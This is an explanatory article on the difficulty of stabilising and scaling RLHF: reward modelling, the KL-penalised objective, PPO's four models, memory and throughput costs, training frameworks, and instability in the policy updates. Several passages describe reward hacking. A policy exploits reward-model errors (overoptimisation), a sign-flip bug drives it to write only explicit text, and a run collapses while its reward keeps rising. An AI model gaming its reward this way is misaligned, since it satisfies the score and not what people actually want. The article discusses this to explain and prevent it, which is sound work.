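# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to stabilise and scale

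## What happens in an RLHF run, and which models take part?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer grows one token at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This makes the model good at producing plausible continuations, but a plausible continuation of a question can be another question or a fluent falsehood. RLHF trains this model further, towards answers that people would choose. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains by trial and error to produce answers that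 the second model scores highly.

RLHF uses comparisons because nobody can write a formula for most of what users want. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, where someone who cannot define what makes a joke funny can still pick the funnier of two jokes.

The idea is older than today's language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made it work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots, using comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended it to text, training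 GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested it mainly on Reddit posts, and labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the posters' own.

InstructGPT then established the standard recipe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general instructions, starting from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes this pipeline as the standard one, with direct preference optimisation as the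 best-known way to skip part of it.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

About 40 contractors did the human work for InstructGPT. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, used 12,725 prompts with human-written answers. The model still learns by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on better text. This stage is limited because the model can only imitate the answers it is given, and good answers are slow and expensive to write.

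Comparing answers is easier, and the second stage, reward modelling, relies on that. For each of 33,207 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. Each ranking contains several preference pairs (36 for nine responses), so there were about ten times as many pairs as prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then took a language model and replaced its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The resulting reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$.

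To get from "people preferred this one" to a number, the method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from pairwise contests. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings is used to estimate who will win.

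Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

over the labelled pairs. If the model puts the preferred response one point ahead, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it puts the preferred response one point behind, the pair adds 1.31. Only the gap matters: add 100 to every score and the loss stays the same. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

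Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate any reward model can be. The labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. If a share $p$ of people favour one response in a pair, two random labellers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 72.6% therefore implies that even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual label at most about 84% of the time. In a test that held out one group of labellers at a time, the reward models matched 72.4% of preferences from labellers in the training data and 69.6% from the others. So roughly three in ten predictions contradicted the human label. Some of these mismatches are model error, but a good part of them come from disagreement between people, which more training cannot remove.

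### The RL objective

The third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), needs prompts but no new labels, because the reward model supplies the scores. InstructGPT used 31,144 prompts. In RL terms, the language model is now a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. As Chaudhari and colleagues explain, the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response is one episode. A rollout is a response that the policy generates for scoring. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 rollouts, about eight for each prompt.

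The *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF reduces the update to the direction in parameter space that makes an action more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the action turned out to be. The action becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adds a limit on how far one update can move the policy.

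If the policy pursued the score alone, it would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a policy trained that way for positive sentiment, and the text is not even grammatical: words such as "these" and "easily" come three times in a row. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before RL:

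$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, measured in nats. For one rollout the net reward is then

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the policy produces two responses to the same prompt. The first scores 2.0 and has a log-probability ratio of 12, so the penalty is 0.6 and the net reward is 1.4. The second scores 2.3, but its ratio is 30, so the penalty is 1.5 and the net reward is 0.8. The second response therefore gets a lower net reward despite its higher score from the reward model.

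Changing $\beta$ can change which response ranks higher, even with the same responses and reward model. At 0.02, the value in the InstructGPT runs, the two responses have net rewards of 1.76 and 1.70, so the first still narrowly leads. At 0.01, the net rewards are 1.88 and 2.00, so the second leads again.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's output, which could otherwise collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Even with the penalty, Ouyang and colleagues found that RL made their models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining data into each update, which added another coefficient to tune.

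### Four models, two of them moving

The reward arrives once, at the end of a response that may run to hundreds of tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit. PPO handles this with another model, the critic (also called the value model), which predicts the reward still to come from a partial response. The difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is the advantage, which sets the sign and size of the update. In the example above, if the critic had predicted 1.1 for this prompt, the first response would have an advantage of +0.3 and the second −0.3, so the update would make the first more likely and the second less likely. If the critic had predicted 1.6, both advantages would be negative. As long as the prediction is used only as a baseline, such errors cancel over enough samples, but each InstructGPT update used a minibatch of 64 rollouts, where they add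 noise.

| Model | Job in the RL stage | Starting point | Size in the largest InstructGPT run | During RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the rollouts | Supervised model | 175 billion | Trained |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Same supervised model | 175 billion | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | A fine-tuned GPT-3 | 6 billion | Frozen |
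| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come | Reward model | 6 billion | Trained |

Merging some of these models would save memory. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to run the policy and the reward model as one network with two outputs, but could not get it to work. They had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model and two million episodes for the policy, and making enough passes over the smaller dataset to keep the scores accurate led to overfitting. The policy and the critic avoid this imbalance because they train on the same rollouts. Stiennon and colleagues still gave the critic its own parameters, after finding that in a shared network its early updates partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining.

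### How the parts depend on one another

In ordinary supervised learning, the data stay fixed while the model changes. In an RLHF run, the data change too, because the policy generates the rollouts that the other models process. The reward model scores these rollouts but learned from different text. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, took most of their comparisons from supervised models and only some from policies already trained with PPO. While rollouts still resemble the reward model's training text, the scores should be about as reliable as the validation figures. As the resemblance weakens, those figures become a weaker guide to the scores' accuracy. Chaudhari and colleagues call the result misgeneralisation, meaning inaccurate rewards for inputs that training did not cover.

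The critic then trains on these scores, which are also combined with its predictions to compute the advantages used to update the policy. The updated policy writes somewhat different rollouts, which the reward model has to score. The critic is already slightly out of date for these rollouts because it was fitted to the previous policy's results. An error anywhere in this loop changes the data that every other part receives on the next pass, and this coupling causes most of the trouble with RLHF.

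The objective itself shows how hard the policy will lean on a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the policy that would maximise it exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05, a response that the reward model overrates by half a point gets $e^{10}$ times the weight it should, a factor of about 22,000. Real runs stop short of this optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million continuations, and longer training closed most of it. So more training does what it should, and it also brings the policy closer to a target that has the reward model's errors built in. (The later name for the damage is overoptimisation.)

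One option is to keep collecting comparisons on the current policy's output and retrain the reward model as RL proceeds, as Christiano and colleagues did. This keeps the scores relevant, but the reward then changes during training too. Christiano's team chose their RL algorithms partly for robustness to this. Ziegler and colleagues ran the same kind of interleaved system for text. They found that a bug in any one task (gathering labels, training the reward model or training the policy) would break the whole process, and that they could hardly debug one part while the others were running.

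One of their bugs shows how effectively RLHF can optimise for the wrong goal. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. Usually that would have produced gibberish, which is easy to notice, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings. The policy was now rewarded for low ratings, and it soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

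### Unstable, or expensive?

People who call RLHF hard to work with may be making either of two complaints, and evidence for one does not support the other.

A run is unstable if it diverges, or if its outcome depends on small settings or on chance. Ziegler and colleagues encountered the second, milder form. Runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they used a controller that adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to keep the divergence near a target. They also attributed one policy's poor results to randomness in RL, and cautioned that a gap between two ways of collecting labels might be largely noise, since repeating runs with human labellers cost too much.

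The sensitivity is uneven, though. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter reward model, changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but going over the data more than once quickly ruined the model. Saying that RLHF is unstable is therefore not much use without specifying which part is unstable, at what size, and with respect to which setting.

Poor scaling means that costs rise steeply, or gains shrink, as models, labels and computation grow. Even a stable run can have this problem. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on the RL stage for one model of 6.7 billion parameters, and the training labels took thousands of hours of human work. Each doubling of the comparison data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons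 to 64,000, which is three doublings, therefore added a little over three points. If the trend continued, the next three points would take roughly 450,000 more comparisons.

Instability and the amount of computation required can both affect a single decision, such as how large to make the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy on scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They considered a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which had the potential to predict labels better, but decided against it for two reasons given in their appendix. Training at that size was less stable, which made the large reward model a poor starting point for the critic. A reward model and critic of that size would also have greatly increased the computation PPO needs, since the four models together would have held 700 billion parameters instead of 362 billion. In preliminary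 experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained steadily across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies, so Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size.

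## How much memory and time does it take to run the models together?

A model in training takes up about eight times as much memory as a frozen model of the same size because of what the optimiser has to store. Most large-scale training uses mixed precision, in which the GPUs (the processors that run these models) do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, while a 32-bit copy of the weights accumulates updates too small to register at 16 bits. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares.

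| Stored for each parameter | Trained model | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 bytes | – |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 bytes | – |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 bytes | – |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Total for 7 billion parameters | 112 GB | 14 GB |

Supervised fine-tuning trains one model, so at 7 billion parameters it needs 112 GB. PPO with four models of that size trains the policy and the critic and keeps the other two frozen:

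$$2 \times 112 + 2 \times 14 = 252 \text{ GB}.$$

An A100, the GPU used in several of the experiments below, has at most 80 GB of memory. Fine-tuning therefore needs at least two A100s and PPO at least four, not counting the memory needed to process text.

Processing text also takes memory. Training stores activations, the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. Generation stores a cache of what the model has computed for earlier tokens, so that it doesn't repeat that work for each new one. In the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. A 1,024-token prompt with a 1,024-token response takes about 1.1 GB, and a batch of 1,024 of them would take 1.1 TB if processed all at once. Software therefore works through the batch in portions small enough to fit in the free memory.

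The 16-byte figure is a convention, and some systems use more. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) kept gradients at 32 bits, which raises the count to 18 bytes and the four-model total to 280 GB.

### Ways to need less memory

The simplest way to save memory is to shrink the reward model and the critic. By the same count, InstructGPT's largest policy and its reference model need 3,150 GB, while the reward model and critic, with 6 billion parameters each, add only 108 GB. If all four models had 175 billion parameters, the total would have been 6,300 GB.

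Offloading moves data that the GPU doesn't currently need into ordinary computer memory. Adam's averages and the 32-bit weights make up 12 of the 16 bytes, so offloading them would cut the 252 GB to 84 GB, but data would have to move between the two memories. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offloaded Adam's data in all its benchmark runs. Keeping data on the GPU can also slow training. *RLHFSpec* (2025) attributes OpenRLHF's low throughput in its tests to model parameters that stayed on the GPUs, leaving room only for small training batches.

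Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of trained parameters. The original weight matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used adapters of rank 128 for the policy and the critic. At that rank, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 1 million trained parameters instead of 16.8 million.

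Adapters alone still leave four frozen base models in memory. Santacroce and colleagues noticed that two of them are redundant. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so switching off its adapter recovers the reference model, and the same works for the critic and the reward model. Their Hydra-PPO uses a single base model with one output layer for the next token, another for the reward, and separate adapters for the policy and the critic. They train both output layers on the same comparisons before RL begins, which avoids the data imbalance that Ziegler and colleagues could not overcome.

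| Method (Llama 7B) | Base models | Batch per GPU | Memory per GPU | Generating and scoring, per sample | Updating, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 4 | 1 | 220 GB (estimate) | – | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 4 | 1 | 68.0 GB | 17.23 s | 1.52 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 71.1 GB | 4.88 s | 1.59 s |

Hydra-PPO uses slightly more memory in this comparison because Santacroce and colleagues used the memory they saved for a larger batch. Total time per sample fell by 65%, entirely because generating and scoring took less time.

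Full PPO didn't fit on their machine, so its memory figure was extrapolated from a smaller model. The figure includes 111.8 GB of model data on each of eight GPUs, which split Adam's data between them but each held a full copy of everything else. The byte count above gives 105 GB for the same setup, so the estimate looks reasonable.

Hydra-PPO had a mixed effect on quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, its average win rate on Llama 7B was 55.5%, against 50.7% for PPO with LoRA. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Hydra-PPO did worse, with 52.3% against 56.6%. A variant in which the policy and the critic shared one adapter did worse than supervised fine-tuning on Llama 7B and was highly unstable, which fits the earlier finding by Stiennon and colleagues that the critic needs its own parameters. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *RPEG*, accordingly treat sharing a network between policy and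 critic as a change to the model that PPO trains, not just a way to run the same algorithm with fewer resources.

### One step, in order

A PPO step contains six jobs. First, the policy generates responses. The reward model, reference model and critic each process them, and then the policy and critic each train on the results.

Whether a job is limited by memory traffic or by arithmetic depends on which takes longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, use a standard approximation that assumes the two can overlap:

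$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\; \frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{arithmetic speed}}\right).$$

An A100 GPU can nominally read about 2 TB per second from memory and do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. When a 7-billion-parameter policy generates one response, the GPU has to read all 14 GB of weights for every new token, which takes 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 0.05 milliseconds, so the processor spends almost all its time waiting for data. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a response of 1,024 tokens takes at least 7 seconds.

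Scoring that response is far quicker. All 1,024 tokens already exist, so a reward model of the same size can process them together in about 50 milliseconds, reading its weights only once. Scoring takes roughly as much arithmetic as generation, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs, as it does for the reference model and the critic. The update takes about three times as much arithmetic as a scoring pass and also needs memory for activations, gradients and Adam's optimiser state.

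Generating many responses together uses the hardware more efficiently, because each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. On the figures above, memory traffic stops being the limit at around 150 simultaneous responses, ignoring the time to read the cache. Kim and colleagues describe how arithmetic limits generation at first, when the batch is large, and memory traffic becomes the limit as responses finish and the batch shrinks.

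Hu and colleagues timed the phases for Llama 2 models with all four models running. These are the times for 1,024 prompts:

| Phase | 7B, 16 GPUs | 70B, 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 263 s (56%) | 2,253 s (50%) |
| Sending updated weights to the generation engine | 4 s (1%) | 112 s (2%) |
| Computing scores and probabilities | 33 s (7%) | 323 s (7%) |
| Training | 171 s (36%) | 1,801 s (40%) |
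| Total | 471 s | 4,489 s |

In a separate profile in the same paper, generation's share was 80% for the 7B model, so this depends a good deal on the set-up. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, policy generation and policy training together took 58.9% of the step, which leaves about two-fifths for the other three models and for moving data.

Newer measurements mostly show generation taking a larger share of the time. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured 66–72% for 14-billion-parameter models writing up to 16,000 tokens. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms on a much smaller model, and Kim and colleagues found nearly 70%. The highest figures are from *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), for 32-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and code. Generation took 84–91% of the time with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95%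 with a limit of 32,000 or more.

These newer figures don't transfer directly to ordinary RLHF. Gao and colleagues and He and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic to run or train, and they scored many of their tasks with rules instead of a reward model. Their policies also wrote long chains of reasoning. In the task closest to RLHF, Gao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter language model as the judge, and generation took 71% of the time, scoring 7% and training 22%. For RLHF with short answers and all four models, the figure of about half that Hu and colleagues measured is probably a better guide.

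### The slowest response

In the usual synchronous set-up, the update can't start until every response in the batch is complete. In the runs that Gao and colleagues measured, three-quarters of responses stayed under roughly 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. GPUs that finish their share early sit idle. In measurements by He and colleagues, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

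Better scheduling can shorten generation only up to a limit. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, point out that generation takes at least as long as the total work divided by the number of engines (groups of GPUs that each run a copy of the policy), and at least as long as its longest response. In all their workloads the longest response set the tighter limit, and the median step finished within 1.4% of it. Even a scheduler given every response length in advance changed the finishing time by at most 0.2%. Extra GPUs would also do little to shorten such a step, because the tokens of a response must be generated in order.

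The remaining options are to generate the long responses faster, postpone them or cut them off. Kim and colleagues speed them up with speculative decoding, in which a compressed copy of the policy drafts several tokens and the full policy checks them in one pass. They switch it on only once the batch has shrunk and the GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. This cut generation time by up to 24.2%. Total time fell by less, up to 15.6%, because the other phases took as long as before.

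Gao and colleagues postpone the long responses. They start 25% more prompts and responses than they need, keep the first to finish, and collect the slow prompts for a separate round, so that the training data still include them. Together with other changes, this made training 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with verl, a widely used open-source framework. Gholipour and colleagues cut off long responses once enough others to the same prompt have finished, and move running work between GPUs. This reduced step time by 21–22% on long reasoning tasks. Other systems train the policy while generation continues, but it then learns from responses that an older version generated, which can make training less stable.

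Overlapping the phases within a step is safer but saves less time. In *OPPO* (2025), the reward model starts processing the first part of a response while the policy is still generating the rest. Computing scores and reference probabilities took less than 15% of the time in the runs by Gao and colleagues, so overlapping them fully with generation would save less than 15%.

### Two ways to split the weights

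A large model has to be split across several GPUs, and the best way to split it differs between training and generation. Training has to fit gradients and Adam's data in memory as well as the weights, so it tends to cut the model into many pieces. Generation needs only the weights and the cache. If eight GPUs share one copy of the model during generation, they have to exchange results within every layer for every token, with very little arithmetic to do in between. It's usually faster to cut the model into fewer pieces and run several copies, each handling part of the batch.

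Sheng and colleagues split each model into eight pieces for training on 16 GPUs and varied the number of pieces for generation. Using two pieces instead of eight cut generation time by 60.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and using four cut it by 36.4% for a 13-billion-parameter model. Using fewer pieces than this brought no further gain, because each GPU then had to hold a larger cache.

Switching between the two layouts is called resharding, and it has to happen at every step because the policy's weights have just changed. A 70-billion-parameter policy has 140 GB of weights to move. Sheng and colleagues report in *HybridFlow* that this can take up to 36.4% of a step when training and generation run on different GPUs. Hu and colleagues measured only 2% at that size, but their transfer took 112 seconds, longer than the roughly 88 seconds that the *HybridFlow* results imply for the slowest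 system tested there. Their percentage was probably small because the whole step took more than an hour. Resharding takes up a larger share of each step as the other phases get faster.

HybridFlow reduces the data fetched when switching from training to generation by choosing which GPUs form each copy of the policy, so that every GPU can reuse the piece it already has. Suppose a GPU holds one-eighth of a 7-billion-parameter model for training and needs half of it for generation. It already has 1.75 GB of the 7 GB it needs, so it fetches the other 5.25 GB. DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier framework, first gathers the whole model on every GPU and then discards what that GPU doesn't need. With 16 GPUs, each one fetches about 13 GB and briefly holds all 14 GB. In tests, HybridFlow cut the switching time by 55.2% on average and by up to 89.1% for the 70-billion-parameter models.

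### What better frameworks achieve

HybridFlow's other main idea is to have one central program decide the order in which the models run and pass data between them, while each GPU manages its own calculations within a model. This makes it easier to change the algorithm without slowing down the calculations. HybridFlow also searches for the best way to place the models on the GPUs. Four models can share GPUs in 15 different groupings, and the best one depends on the size of the cluster. Putting all four on the same GPUs was fastest with 16 to 64 GPUs, but giving each model its own set was faster with 128 GPUs and 13-billion-parameter models.

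Sheng and colleagues tested HybridFlow on up to 128 A100s with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using PPO and two related algorithms. They measured speed-ups of 1.53 to 20.57 times over DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner. The smallest was over OpenRLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter model on all 128 GPUs. The largest was over NeMo-Aligner, which spent up to 81.2% of its step on generation because its generation engine lacked the cache. With PPO, the average speed-up was 3.67 times over DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times over OpenRLHF. For fairness to the older systems, all responses had the same length, so the results don't measure the time spent waiting for slow ones.

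The public version of HybridFlow is verl, which has become the usual baseline. In tests by their own developers, recent systems typically beat it by less than HybridFlow beat its predecessors. Besta and colleagues, who search over placement, overlap and how each model is split, report a median speed-up of 1.49 times over verl and a maximum of 2.48. *RLHFSpec*, which also uses speculative decoding, reports an average speed-up of 1.47 times on one dataset and 1.42 on another.

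Larger gains appear on very large clusters, where verl's central program becomes a bottleneck because all the intermediate data pass through it. *DistFlow* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has each GPU's worker load and pass on its own share of the data. In the paper's tests, this ran 1.09 to 1.64 times as fast as verl with PPO and up to 2.62 times as fast with GRPO. The headline speed-up of 7 times comes from vision-language models at the largest batch size verl could handle. For a 72-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, that batch size was only 16.

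DistFlow also kept 93.9% of ideal scaling for a 32-billion-parameter model as the cluster grew, compared with an average of 66.8% for HybridFlow, but the HybridFlow test was harder. Wang and colleagues enlarged DistFlow's batch along with the cluster, while Sheng and colleagues kept HybridFlow's batch fixed, so each GPU had less work as the cluster grew. The PPO runs with DistFlow also used a simple reward function instead of a reward model, so they had one fewer large model to place and run than ordinary RLHF.

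## Why do the policy updates become unstable?

A run with enough memory and good scheduling can still fail because of its policy updates. Each update is based on a few dozen or a few hundred responses, and a bad update leaves a worse policy to generate the next batch.

### From the policy gradient to PPO

For one prompt, RL tries to raise the average net reward over all possible responses, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters:

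$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute a sum over every possible response, so training needs an average that a sample can estimate. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big].$$

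This is the policy gradient. (The KL penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.) Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves the average unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A good baseline makes each sample less noisy, which is why PPO weights its updates by the advantage instead of the raw reward. Lambert notes that algorithms in this family differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they constrain the update. PPO estimates advantages with a critic and constrains the update by clipping.

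The policy gradient holds only for responses from the current policy. PPO makes several updates from each batch, and after the first of them the rollouts come from a slightly older policy. It corrects for this with a probability ratio for each token,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

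where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of +0.3. Raising the token's probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, and after that the objective is flat. With an advantage of −0.3, the incentive to lower the probability runs out at 0.8. If the ratio has gone the wrong way, say to 1.5 with an advantage of −0.3, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still pushes the probability down.

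Clipping therefore removes the incentive to change the policy too much on one batch, but it doesn't limit the change. All tokens share the same parameters, so gradients from other tokens can push a clipped token's probability further, and the clipped token's own gradient is zero, so it doesn't push back. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence.

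Small changes in token probabilities also multiply across a response. If each of 300 tokens becomes 5% more likely, well inside the clipping range, the whole response becomes about 2.3 million times as likely. The clipping range also moves, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is updated with every new batch. A token that gains 20% per batch goes from a probability of 0.1% to 11% in 26 batches. Only the KL penalty, which always refers to the same frozen model, penalises this drift. Finally, clipping does not correct the sign of the advantage, so if the sign is wrong, PPO still takes a small step in the wrong direction.

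### When the critic is wrong

Suppose responses to a prompt earn an average reward of 1.0 and one response earns 1.2. If the critic predicts 1.5, the advantage is −0.3 instead of +0.2, and the update makes a better-than-average response less likely.

The baseline argument implies that such errors cancel on average, and a toy case shows how. Let the policy choose between response A, with a reward of 1.2, and response B, with a reward of 0.8, each with a probability of 50%. These are the gradients on A's score inside the policy (its logit), where positive numbers favour A:

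| Critic's prediction | Gradient if the policy samples A | Gradient if it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (correct) | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 1.5 (too high) | −0.15 | +0.35 | +0.10 |

In this example, every sample pushes the policy in the right direction if the critic is correct, but half push it in the wrong direction if the critic is wrong, and only their average is still right. Averaging 64 samples reduces the typical error to about 0.03. Real batches spread their samples over many prompts and a vast number of possible responses, so averaging reduces the error much less.

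In practice the critic is usually more than a baseline. Full rewards are noisy, so PPO implementations use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which substitutes the critic's later predictions for part of the actual reward. With no discounting and a single reward $R$ after the last token $T$, the GAE formula works out as

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) \;-\; V(s_t),$$

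where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction just before token $t$. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the reward minus the prediction. At 0.95, a common setting, the reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end. The advantage of that token is almost entirely the difference between the critic's predictions over the next 20 tokens or so and its prediction now.

If the critic's predictions are all 0.5 too high, the advantages of early tokens barely change, because each one compares the predictions before and after the token and the error nearly cancels. The last token has no later prediction to cancel the error, so its advantage is off by the full 0.5. An uneven error is worse. If the critic predicts 0.5 too much whenever a response contains a certain polite phrase, the token that completes the phrase gets an undeserved advantage of about +0.5, whatever score the response later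 receives. Averaging over more samples doesn't remove this error, which persists until the critic's predictions improve.

The critic also has to track the policy's expected reward, which changes during training. Suppose the average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.3 but the critic still predicts 1.0. A response with a reward of 1.2 then gets a positive advantage, although it is now below average.

The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score finished responses, not to make predictions from partial ones. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) started it from the supervised model instead, and the runs converged to similar results. Training the critic alone before the first policy update did help, and they recommended this instead of the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually.

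### A collapse with a rising reward curve

In 2023, when few open implementations of PPO for language models existed, Zheng and colleagues ran that critic test as part of a search for which of the many tricks from older RL work mattered. They trained a Chinese-language model of 7 billion parameters with ordinary PPO. The training loss stabilised and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers correspondingly better. The loss and reward curves did not show that the policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated.

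Comparing good and bad runs revealed three signs of collapse. In the collapsed runs, the KL divergence from the reference model climbed, responses became uniformly longer and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures the policy's uncertainty about its own text. A value of 20 means the policy is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. All three measures come from the policy's outputs and probabilities, so an error in the reward model can't directly make them look good.

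| Change | Result | Part of PPO-max? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation | Same course as without it | Not on its own |
| Normalising rewards and clipping extreme ones | Steadier, though some settings seemed only to delay collapse | Yes |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar effect, harder to tune | No |
| KL penalty on every token | Lasting stability | Yes |
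| Bonus for more varied output (entropy bonus) | Worked only with the right settings and code | No |
| Training the critic first | Steadier | Yes |
| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | Severe loss of language ability | No |

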